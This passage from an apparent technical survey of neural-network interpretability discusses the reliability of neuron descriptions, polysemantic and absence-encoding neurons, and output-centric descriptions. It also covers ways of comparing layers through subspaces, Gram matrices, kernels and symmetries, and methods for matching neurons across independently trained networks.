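For IoU, the relevant sample size is the number of inputs for which the neuron is on, the concept is present, or both. In this example, that would be about 500 of the 10,000 inputs, which gives a margin of 0.10. This margin is more than twice the cut-off in *Network Dissection*, although that paper compares pixels rather than whole images.

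Yan and colleagues also test whether a description is stable. They draw 100 new datasets from the original one, each the same size, so some inputs appear several times and others not at all. They repeat the search on each and record the winning concept. Instead of a single answer, they report the most frequent winners that together account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. The table shows their results for three image classifiers:

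| Method | Measure | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Runs won by the most frequent concept | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect | Runs won by the most frequent concept | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network Dissection | Concepts needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Concepts needed to cover 90% of runs | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |

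For ConvNeXt-Base, even the most frequent concept from Network Dissection came first in barely a quarter of the runs, so a single label would depend largely on chance. Yan and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that the reported set contains the right concept. The bound assumes that this concept is among the candidates and beats every other by a fixed margin. It also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same inputs.

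### Descriptions that change with the dataset

Resampling a dataset of photographs can't show what would happen with a different kind of input, because it only reuses the same photographs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this with BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most in four collections of text.

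The sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one collection would have suggested a clear description of the neuron, but no description fitted all three.

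Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets, compared with 14% of random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Randomly chosen directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82% of sets.

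Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons. First, the four collections occupy different regions of BERT's 768-dimensional space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ between collections. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction have something in common. A shared theme among top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron detects that theme. Annotators also sometimes saw patterns that other annotators did not.

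Some relationships between words and neurons held across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked how often a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. This happened for 23–30% of word-neuron pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. They recommend testing every description on several datasets.

### Neurons with several triggers

A description can also fail because the neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. *DUNE* (2026) describes one neuron in a small Gemma language model that responds to both code for styling web pages and conversational prose, and another that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The second neuron's automated description still scored 0.93, so a high score doesn't rule out polysemanticity. *DUNE* divides each neuron into smaller units that are easier to describe. *NeuronScope*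 (2026) argues that giving polysemantic neurons a single description produces vague generalisations, and instead repeatedly revises descriptions by checking them against the neuron's activations.

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on the words available to describe it. The output neuron of Network A responds to 01 and 10. It has two triggers if the only available descriptions are "just the first input" and "just the second", but one trigger if "exactly one input" is also available. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point more generally by defining a concept as a set of inputs. Under this definition, the inputs that activate a neuron always form a concept, whether or not people have a name for it.

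Their definition also explains why searching for the neurons that respond to a concept can give different answers from searching for the concepts a neuron responds to. If three neurons respond to every tiger and one of them also responds to cars, a search for tiger neurons finds all three, but "tiger" only partly describes the one that also responds to cars. Requiring all three to be active can still single out tigers.

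The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly are especially likely to miss its additional triggers. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in ResNet-50 that responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Methods that used only the highest activations missed the neuron's response to dogs.

A neuron's weaker activations also affect the network's performance. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the change in the network's accuracy and loss on 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for 31%.

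Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. In Network A, for example, h1 equals OR plus AND on the four binary inputs, so neither concept alone describes it. In a late layer of ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38 for these sums, which leaves most of the variation unexplained but is higher than the 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection.

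### Neurons that respond to an absence

The neuron g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) is on for the input 10 and off for 11, so it activates only when x2 is absent. Its top example, 10, contains only x1 and doesn't show what could turn the neuron off. The least activating input, 01, is more informative if the researcher looks at the pre-activation. ReLU outputs 0 for both 00 and 01, but their pre-activations are 0 and −1, which shows that x2 suppresses the neuron.

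Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. They look for such concepts by minimising a neuron's pre-activation instead of maximising it.

To test whether image features can suppress a channel in trained image classifiers, a small patch was pasted into a corner of each of the 100 images that activated the channel most. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with the patches that activated the channel least. In ResNet-50, these averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. Because random patches reduced activation much less, the larger drop does not come merely from disturbing the image. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer. Channels that responded to one dog breed often seemed to be suppressed by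 features of similar breeds, which could help the network tell them apart.

Adding "not" to a list of concepts is not enough to find these cases. A neuron that responds to indoor scenes might match "not sky" on a probe dataset because photographs of rooms rarely show the sky, even if adding sky to an image would not change the neuron's activation. Hesse and colleagues tested descriptions with "not" from an earlier method and found that inserting the excluded concepts lowered activations no more than inserting random patches did.

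Overlooking an absence can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier of skin lesions on images in which every benign case had a colourful patch. They applied a standard correction to stop the network from using the patch as a sign that a lesion was benign, but it still used a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. When only malignant cases had patches, the network recognised only 17% of the malignant cases. Correcting for both the presence and the absence of the patch raised this to 43%.

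### What happens after a neuron activates

Even a perfect description of what activates a neuron leaves out the neuron's effect on the rest of the network. In Network A, h2 computes AND, and it lowers the output because its outgoing weight is −2. If the weight were 2, h2 would raise the output, but its function of the input and its description would be the same. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It could make the next word start with a capital letter or help the model count sentences.

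The simplest way to measure a neuron's effect is ablation, which means setting its value to zero, as in the earlier comparison of Networks A and B. Feucht and Bau report that ablating a single "snow" neuron reduced a scene classifier's accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. This supports the idea that the network uses the neuron to recognise ski resorts.

Ablation scoring also tests a description, by replacing a neuron's real values with the ones its description predicts and measuring how much the network's output changes. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means the description does no better than using the neuron's average value. Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums scored 0.07 in ResNet-50, compared with 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect. These scores show whether a description is accurate where accuracy affects the network's output, but they don't show what the neuron contributes to that output.

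Huang and colleagues tested whether changing the neurons that represent a concept changes a model's output. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has for the year 2000 should change the answer to 2001. They found no task in which changing one neuron had such an effect. They then changed the values of whole groups of neurons. On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activations closely followed the concept worked much better, so the concepts did affect the output, but through hundreds of neurons at once.

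Another approach is to describe a neuron's effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) does this for neurons and sparse autoencoder features in two ways. The first multiplies the feature's direction in the model by the matrix that normally turns the model's final values into a score for each token. The tokens with the highest and lowest scores suggest what the feature promotes or suppresses. The second sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then turns either list of tokens into a description.

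One feature activated mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but promoted words about war. Together, these two facts suggest that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact would have shown alone.

To compare the methods, Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated three sets of text, one with the feature at a high value and two with other features raised instead. A language model then had to pick the set that fitted the description, which it would do a third of the time by guessing. For one group of features in Gemma-2, descriptions based on triggers succeeded 49% of the time and those based on outputs 55–57%. Trigger descriptions were better at predicting which inputs would activate a feature, and combining the two kinds usually gave the best results on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand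 for 100 features and found them similar for only 41. *ADAG* (2026) gives each neuron separate descriptions of the text that activates it and the continuations it promotes.

Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Some features seem dead because they never activate on the probe dataset, so there are no top examples to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts for 1,850 such features, using the tokens each feature promotes and suppresses. They activated 62% of the features from the model's main stream of values between layers, but only 9% of those from its feedforward layers. Their methods work less well for features that are not naturally expressed in words, such as those that track a token's position in the text.

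## A layer as a set of functions, a subspace or a kernel

Some details of a layer's representation matrix, such as the order of its columns, are arbitrary. Researchers who compare layers therefore usually replace the matrix with a set of functions, a subspace or a kernel, each of which leaves out such details. The choice determines which layers count as the same.

### The set of neurons

The most detailed option treats a layer as an unordered set of its neurons' functions. For Network A's hidden layer, it keeps the activation vectors (0, 1, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 1) but ignores which is h1 and which is h2. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, represent each neuron as an unlabelled point in a space with one dimension per probe input. Two layers are the same if their points coincide. Duplicate neurons count separately, so a layer with two neurons that compute AND differs from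 a layer with only one.

### The subspace

The span of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted sums. A weighted sum of h1 and h2 has the form a(0, 1, 1, 2) + b(0, 0, 0, 1) = (0, a, a, 2a + b), so Network A's hidden layer spans all vectors of the form (0, s, s, t). Network B's spans all vectors of the form (0, s, t, 0). The two subspaces share only the multiples of (0, 1, 1, 0), and the vector (0, 1, 1, 0) is XOR, the function both output neurons compute.

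*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) represents a group of neurons by its span because the next layer uses the group only through weighted sums. If two groups have the same span, every weighted sum of one is also a weighted sum of the other, so the next layer can get the same information from either.

The argument is short in matrix form. Let X be the representation matrix, W the next layer's weights and A any invertible matrix. Replacing X with XA mixes the neurons, and replacing W with A⁻¹W undoes the mixing:

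(XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW

For example, suppose neurons computing OR and AND replaced h1 and h2. On the binary inputs, OR equals h1 − h2 and AND equals h2, so the span is the same. The output h1 − 2h2 becomes OR − AND, so the outgoing weights change from 1 and −2 to 1 and −1.

The subspace doesn't record scale, since dividing a neuron's values by a thousand doesn't change the line it spans. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues object in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that scale matters in practice. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which activations vary most, and networks trained from different random weights tend to agree on those directions. The subspace also becomes uninformative when a layer is wide. With four probe inputs, any four neurons with linearly independent activation vectors span every possible vector of four entries, whatever they compute.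 Some convolutional layers have more neurons than there are training images.

### The Gram matrix

The third object describes how the layer arranges the inputs. The Gram matrix XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of rows of X. In Network A the rows are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), which gives:

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
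| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

These entries determine all distances between the rows. For example, the squared distance between the rows for 01 and 11 is 1 + 5 − 2 × 2 = 2, which matches the direct calculation (2 − 1)² + (1 − 0)² = 2.

The Gram matrix relates to the layer much as an activation vector relates to a neuron. It samples a function of two inputs, the layer's kernel:

k(x, x′) = φ1(x)φ1(x′) + … + φn(x)φn(x′)

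Here φ1, …, φn are the functions of the layer's n neurons. Each neuron adds its own term. For example, h1 contributes 2 × 2 = 4 of the 5 in the bottom right corner, and h2 contributes 1 × 1 = 1. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) use this decomposition in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* to track what happens when a neuron changes.

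### Different neurons, same geometry

The kernel formula shows that the neurons' functions determine the geometry, meaning the distances and angles between the rows. Kriegeskorte and Wei illustrate this with cells tuned to the orientation of an edge. If the tuning curves are narrow, edges 30 degrees apart may activate entirely different cells, so their representations are as far apart as those of edges 90 degrees apart. If the curves are wide, many cells respond to both edges in the 30-degree pair, so their representations are much closer.

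The geometry does not determine the neurons' functions, however. Suppose that the following weighted sums replace h1 and h2:

| Input | h1 | h2 | (h1 + h2)/√2 | (h1 − h2)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | 0.71 |

The new activation vectors are (0, 0.71, 0.71, 2.12) and (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71). The inner product of the rows for 01 and 11 is 0.71 × 2.12 + 0.71 × 0.71 = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, as before. The inner product of the row for 11 with itself is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5, and that of the row for 01 with itself is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The row for 10 equals the row for 01, and the row for 00 is still zero, so the Gram matrix is unchanged.

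The same happens with any rotation or reflection Q, because QQᵀ is the identity matrix:

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

(The change in the table is strictly a reflection. Reversing the sign of the last column would make it a rotation by 45 degrees.)

The individual neurons are quite different, though. The second new neuron computes OR multiplied by 0.71, and neither new neuron computes AND. Kriegeskorte and Wei note that the geometry therefore can't show whether a few selective neurons carry the information about a distinction or many neurons share it. It does show how well a decoder could read out that distinction if any noise is equally strong in all directions and the same for every input.

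### Nested groups of transformations

Each of the three objects ignores a particular group of changes to the representation matrix. Klabunde and colleagues define the groups by the matrix that multiplies X on the right:

| Group | Effect on the neurons | Objects that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations | Reorders them | Set, Gram matrix and subspace |
| Orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections) | Replaces them with weighted sums that preserve distances and angles between rows | Gram matrix and subspace |
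| Invertible linear transformations | Replaces them with any weighted sums from which the originals are recoverable | Subspace |

The groups are nested, because every permutation matrix is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible. Klabunde and colleagues also list two simpler changes. Multiplying the whole matrix by one positive number preserves angles but not distances, and adding a constant to each neuron preserves distances but generally not angles. The largest group they consider is the affine transformations, which combine an invertible linear transformation with added constants.

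Kornblith and colleagues point out that ignoring both rotations and the scale of each neuron means ignoring every invertible mixing of the neurons, which leaves only the subspace. This is because any invertible matrix is the product of a rotation or reflection, a separate rescaling of each coordinate, and another rotation or reflection.

The right group depends on what the coordinates mean. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations whose axes stand for scales such as "bright" to "dark". Rotating the representations would mix the scales, so it makes little sense to call the result equivalent to the original.

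### Changes that leave the output intact

One way to choose a group is to include the changes to a layer that the network's weights can compensate for. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer doesn't change the output if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. A ReLU neuron can also be rescaled, because multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its activation by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c keeps the output the same.

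A rotation before the ReLU can change which functions the network can compute. In Network B, the hidden pre-activations are x1 − x2 and x2 − x1. Replacing them with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, gives 0 and √2(x1 − x2). After the ReLU, both new neurons output 0 for the inputs 00 and 01. No outgoing weights can give these two inputs different outputs, so the network can't compute XOR.

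Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, identify the invertible matrices A that can mix a layer's neurons before an activation function g and have a matching matrix B, such that applying A and then g always gives the same result as applying g and then B. The next layer's weights can then cancel B. For ReLU, the only such A are permutations combined with a positive rescaling of each neuron. For the sigmoid, only permutations work, and with no activation function, every invertible matrix does.

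They tested this on a small convolutional image classifier. After transforming one layer's pre-activations, they froze that layer and the earlier ones and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. Random permutations with positive rescaling reduced accuracy much less than random rotations did.

This limits the argument for the subspace. The next layer can undo any invertible mixing of a ReLU layer's outputs, but ReLU neurons with the same inputs could not have produced most of the mixed values. For example, a ReLU neuron in the first layer cannot compute OR. To output 1 on 01, 10 and 11, it would need w1 + b, w2 + b and w1 + w2 + b all to equal 1. That forces both weights to be 0 and the bias to be 1, so the neuron would also output 1 on 00.

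The changes a network can absorb don't match any of the three objects exactly either. All of the following leave Network A's output as it was:

| Change | Set of neurons | Subspace | Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap h1 and h2 | Same | Same | Same |
| Double h2 and halve its outgoing weight | Different | Same | Different |
| Add a copy of h2 and split the outgoing weight between the two | Different | Same | Different |
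| Add g1 from Network B with an outgoing weight of 0 | Different | Different | Different |

Doubling h2 raises the bottom right entry of the Gram matrix from 5 to 8, and copying h2 instead raises it to 6. Theiss and colleagues prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of changes that preserve the output can be made by rescaling, duplicating and adding neurons, or by reversing these steps.

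They also trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random weights and found six distinct solutions in two families. The families compute different functions away from the training inputs, as Networks A and B do, and their Gram matrices are nearly uncorrelated. With extra neurons, Gram matrices can differ just as much between networks that compute exactly the same function. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the geometry can become unique again if one selects the equivalent networks with the smallest weights.

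### Privileged bases

A layer's neurons are the coordinate axes of the space that contains its instance representations. Elhage and colleagues say that such a space has a privileged basis if something in the architecture makes these axes special. An activation function does this because it acts on each axis separately. They usually reserve "neuron" for an axis in a privileged basis, because it only makes sense to ask whether axes are interpretable if the basis is privileged, though a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that they are.

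Word embeddings, the vectors with which a language model represents its vocabulary, have no privileged basis. Multiplying all of them by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that read them by M⁻¹, gives a model that behaves identically but has completely different embedding coordinates. Researchers can still study directions in this space, for instance by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" to get a direction related to gender.

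Godfrey and colleagues checked whether activation functions make neurons easier to interpret. They used *Network Dissection* to count the channels that match a human concept in an image classifier, then gradually rotated the layer's axes and counted again. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the count fell as the axes moved away from the original channels. It did not fall in a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU at the end of each block, and it rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function there. However, these two networks had far fewer matching channels than the ordinary ResNet-50 before any rotation.

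### Why the residual stream has directions but no obvious neurons

In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, each token has a long vector called the residual stream. Every layer multiplies this vector by a weight matrix, computes an output from the product, and adds that output to the vector. The feedforward layers contain ordinary neurons, but no activation function acts on the residual stream's coordinates.

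Rotating the stream therefore need not change the model's output. If an orthogonal matrix Q turns the stream's vector x into Qx, each matrix W that reads the stream has to become WQᵀ, and each matrix W that writes to it has to become QW. Reading the stream then gives WQᵀQx = Wx, and everything a layer adds to the stream is rotated by Q. *ARO* (2026) stresses that all layers, the word embeddings and the matrix that produces the token scores have to share one rotation.

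A normalisation step usually sits between the stream and each layer. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that the common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by a measure of its length, which a rotation does not change. Other invertible mixings can change the length. For example, doubling the first coordinate of (3, 4) gives (6, 4) and increases the length from 5 to 7.2, so the second coordinate would be smaller after normalisation even though the doubling did not change it. An older version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from the others. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), one can move this subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices and rewrite the model with RMSNorm.

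Other parts of a transformer have different symmetries. An attention head computes how much one token draws on another by taking the inner product of two vectors, a query and a key. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) shows that applying any invertible linear map to the queries leaves the result of the standard attention formula unchanged if the keys are transformed to compensate. In the same model, the corresponding symmetry is reordering for feedforward neurons and rotation for the residual stream.

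Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used symmetries of this kind to align the weights of independently trained models. After alignment, prediction error stayed low along the straight line between two GPT-2 models' weights. Reordering neurons alone had often failed to keep it low.

The symmetry may help to explain why annotators found patterns in random directions of BERT's residual stream about as often as in single coordinates.

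In trained models, though, some coordinates stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes reached extreme values. If the stream's features pointed in random directions, their effects would spread over all coordinates and the values would follow a roughly Gaussian distribution. The actual distribution had much heavier tails.

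To find the cause, they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, but the extreme values remained. Rotating the trained model hardly changed its error, so the model did not depend on its original axes. When they built a random rotation into the model before training, it learned just as well, but the extreme values disappeared from the stream and reappeared in the unrotated coordinates in which the layers did their calculations.

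They mainly suspect Adam, the training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so depends on the choice of axes. The follow-up post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that if you rotate the weights, train, and then reverse the rotation, plain stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. Kornblith and colleagues had defended ignoring rotations partly on the grounds that plain gradient descent does not favour any axes, and this part of their argument does not apply to Adam.

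### An identity that links neurons and inputs

A researcher can compare two layers through their neurons or through the geometry of the inputs. Kornblith and colleagues use an identity to show that one version of each comparison gives the same number.

Let X and Y be the representation matrices of two layers on the same inputs, with columns xj and yk. The squared inner product of two neurons is

(xj · yk)² = Σi Σl Xij Yik Xlj Ylk

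where i and l both run over all inputs. The next step is to add this up over all pairs of neurons. Only Xij and Xlj depend on j, and only Yik and Ylk depend on k, so the sum splits into two factors for each pair of inputs:

Σj Σk (xj · yk)² = Σi Σl (Σj Xij Xlj)(Σk Yik Ylk)

The first bracket is the inner product of rows i and l of X, which is an entry of the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ. The second is the same entry of L = YYᵀ. Therefore

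Σj Σk (xj · yk)² = Σi Σl Kil Lil

The right-hand side multiplies matching entries of the two Gram matrices and adds the products, so it is their inner product.

For the hidden layers of Networks A and B, h1 has an inner product of 1 with both g1 and g2, and h2 has an inner product of 0 with both, so the squares of these four inner products add up to 2. Network B's Gram matrix has only two nonzero entries, a 1 for 01 with itself and a 1 for 10 with itself. Network A's Gram matrix also has a 1 in both places, so the inner product of the two matrices is also 1 + 1 = 2.

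If the rotated neurons from the earlier table replace h1 and h2, all four inner products with g1 and g2 become 0.71. Each square is 0.5, so the total is still 2. The sum measures how much the two layers have in common overall, but not whether individual neurons correspond. If the columns are centred first, the same identity relates the neurons' covariances to the centred Gram matrices. CKA is a normalised version of the resulting sum.

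The identity also reduces computation. With 10,000 inputs and two layers of 500 neurons each, there are 250,000 pairs of neurons between the layers, but each Gram matrix has 100 million entries.

### Infinitely wide layers

For a network with random weights, the kernel completely describes a layer in the limit of infinite width. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) derives this for deep networks whose weights and biases are independent random numbers with mean 0. The variance of the weights has to shrink as the layers widen so that each neuron's weighted sum stays finite.

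A neuron's pre-activation is then the sum of many small random terms, so by the central limit theorem its values on any list of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. If its mean is zero everywhere, its covariance kernel determines its distribution, as *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) notes.

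In a layer of finite width, the neurons are not independent, because they all take the same random values from the previous layer as input. Hanin (2021) proves in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* that this dependence vanishes in the infinite-width limit, for nearly any activation function and many distributions of the weights. The neurons become independent draws from a single distribution of functions, so listing them individually would add nothing about the layer as a whole.

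Each layer's kernel follows from the previous one:

K′(x, x′) = σb² + σw² E[g(u)g(v)]

Here u and v are Gaussian variables with mean 0, variances K(x, x) and K(x′, x′), and covariance K(x, x′), where K is the previous kernel. The constants σb² and σw² set the variances of the biases and weights, and E denotes the average.

For ReLU, the average has an exact formula. Each random ReLU layer makes different inputs more similar. For example, the inputs 01 and 10 are perpendicular, so the cosine between them is 0. In a network without biases, it rises to 1/π, or about 0.32, after the first ReLU layer and to 0.49 after the second.

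These results describe a network before training. Hanin notes that in some very wide networks, training changes each weight so little that the initial statistics still govern the network's behaviour, although this depends on the network's size and on how the random weights are chosen. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the accuracy of trained networks approached that of the corresponding Gaussian process as the layers widened.

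## Matching individual neurons between networks

Two layers can have the same Gram matrix and the same subspace without sharing any neurons. Researchers check whether two networks contain the same neuron by comparing the neurons' activation vectors directly, usually with Pearson correlation, which is unaffected by their scale and baseline.

On the four binary inputs, the hidden neurons of the two XOR networks have these correlations:

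| | g1 | g2 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

For h1 and g1, the centred vectors are (−1, 0, 0, 1) and (−0.25, −0.25, 0.75, −0.25). Their inner product is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so their correlation is 0. For h2 and g1, the inner product is −0.25 and both centred vectors have a squared length of 0.75, so their correlation is −0.25/0.75 = −1/3. By this measure, no hidden neuron of Network A has a counterpart in Network B, although the output neurons have a correlation of 1.

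Correlation only measures how closely a straight line fits two neurons' values, so two neurons can be related even if their correlation is 0. For example, when g1 is on, the input must be 10, so h1 must be 1.

Without the input 11, h2 would be constant and its correlations undefined, so a researcher would have to drop h2 or count its correlations as 0. The correlations of h1 with g1 and g2 would also rise, from 0 to 0.5 each. In a small sample, a single input can therefore determine whether two neurons look alike.

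### Rules for pairing neurons

Let rij be the correlation between neuron i of layer X, which has nX neurons, and neuron j of layer Y, which has nY. The simplest rule pairs each neuron in X with its best partner in Y and averages the correlations:

best-partner score = (1/nX) Σi maxj rij

Several neurons can have the same best match, and the score can depend on the direction of matching. From Network A to Network B, the best correlations are 0 and −1/3, which average −1/6. In the other direction, h1 is the best match for both g1 and g2, and the average is 0.

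One-to-one assignment gives every neuron a partner of its own. For two layers of n neurons, the score is

one-to-one score = maxπ (1/n) Σi ri,π(i)

where π runs over all ways of pairing the neurons. Networks A and B have only two possible pairings. In both, h1 contributes 0 and h2 contributes −1/3, so the score is −1/6. Layers of 96 neurons have about 10^150 pairings, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) uses this rule to line up the neurons of similar layers before merging the layers into one set of weights.

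One-to-one assignment needs layers of equal size. Khosla and Williams remove this restriction with soft matching, which lets a neuron divide itself among several partners:

soft-matching score = maxP Σi Σj Pij rij

The entries of P can't be negative. Each row adds up to 1/nX and each column to 1/nY. Finding the best P is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material as efficiently as possible. Each neuron in X sends out 1/nX of the material, and each neuron in Y receives 1/nY. If the layers are the same size, there is always a best plan in which each neuron in X sends its whole share to a single neuron in Y, so the score equals the one-to-one score. The score is an average of correlations, so it can be negative, as it is for Networks A and B, although Khosla and Williams describe it as lying between 0 and 1.

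They use three small layers to show why best-partner matching favours wide layers. X and Y have three neurons each, and no neuron in X resembles any in Y. Z has six neurons, copies of the three in X and the three in Y. The best-partner score is 1 from X to Z and 1 from Y to Z, but 0 between X and Y. Z looks identical to both only because it has more neurons to match with. A one-to-one rule that leaves Z's extra neurons unpaired gives the same result.

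Under soft matching, each neuron in X must send out a third of the material, but its copy in Z can receive only a sixth. The rest must go to neurons with a similarity of 0, so the score is 3 × 1/6 × 1 = 0.5. This score is fairer to narrow layers, but it doesn't show that Z contains every neuron in X. A researcher who wants to check for that can use the best-partner score from X to Z.

### Convergent learning in image classifiers

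In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked whether networks that start from different random weights end up with the same neurons. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) credits them as the first to ask this directly. They trained four copies of an image classifier modelled on AlexNet, a 2012 network, with accuracies from 58.65% to 58.84%. They treated each channel as a neuron and each position in each validation image as a data point, then looked for matching neurons in the same layer of another copy.

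| Convolutional layer | Neurons with no partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations close to 1 and the worst about 0.3. Best-partner matching and one-to-one assignment mostly agreed on the strong pairs. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated, possibly because the networks use different numbers of neurons for the same job. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one-to-one assignment has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron.

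Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. This supports the strong pairs, but it is weaker evidence about whether neurons without a good partner have a more complicated relationship to the other network.

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the first layer, the sums used 4.7 neurons on average and had a prediction error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons predicted nearly as well as all of them. They concluded that small groups of neurons span the same subspaces in different networks, while the individual neurons often differ. The evidence comes from the first two layers.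 Predictions in the later layers were poor even without the penalty, and they did not know why.

### Matching groups of neurons

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, by Wang and colleagues, describes a group of neurons by its span and precisely defines the search for matching groups. Two groups, one from each network, match if every neuron in either group is approximately a weighted sum of the neurons in the other. The length of the error in each approximation can be at most ε times the length of the neuron's activation vector.

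To find the largest match, the algorithm starts with both complete layers. It removes every neuron that the remaining neurons in the other layer can't reproduce, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. The similarity score is the share of neurons that remain.

The largest match can contain smaller ones. For example, the neurons h1 and h2 match a layer whose neurons compute OR and AND, because both pairs have the same span. h2 also matches the AND neuron on its own, but h1 doesn't match the OR neuron, because h1 is OR plus AND. Wang and colleagues call a match simple if it isn't a combination of smaller matches. Many simple matches with one neuron on each side would mean that the networks share individual neurons.

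Wang and colleagues trained each of several VGG and ResNet image classifiers five times, starting from different random weights. In most convolutional layers the largest match was very small, and in deep networks it was close to zero. Similarity was higher near the input and sometimes near the output. They attribute the similarity near the output to the need for accurate networks to give similar answers. Even there, they found very few small matches, so almost no individual neuron had a counterpart.

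They left open whether this means that the networks learn different things or that subspace matching is a poor measure. Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, argues that it is a poor measure, because two networks can have identical outputs and no match in their hidden layers. The paper's numerical example contains an arithmetic mistake, since its second network outputs 1 and −1 where it should output zeros.

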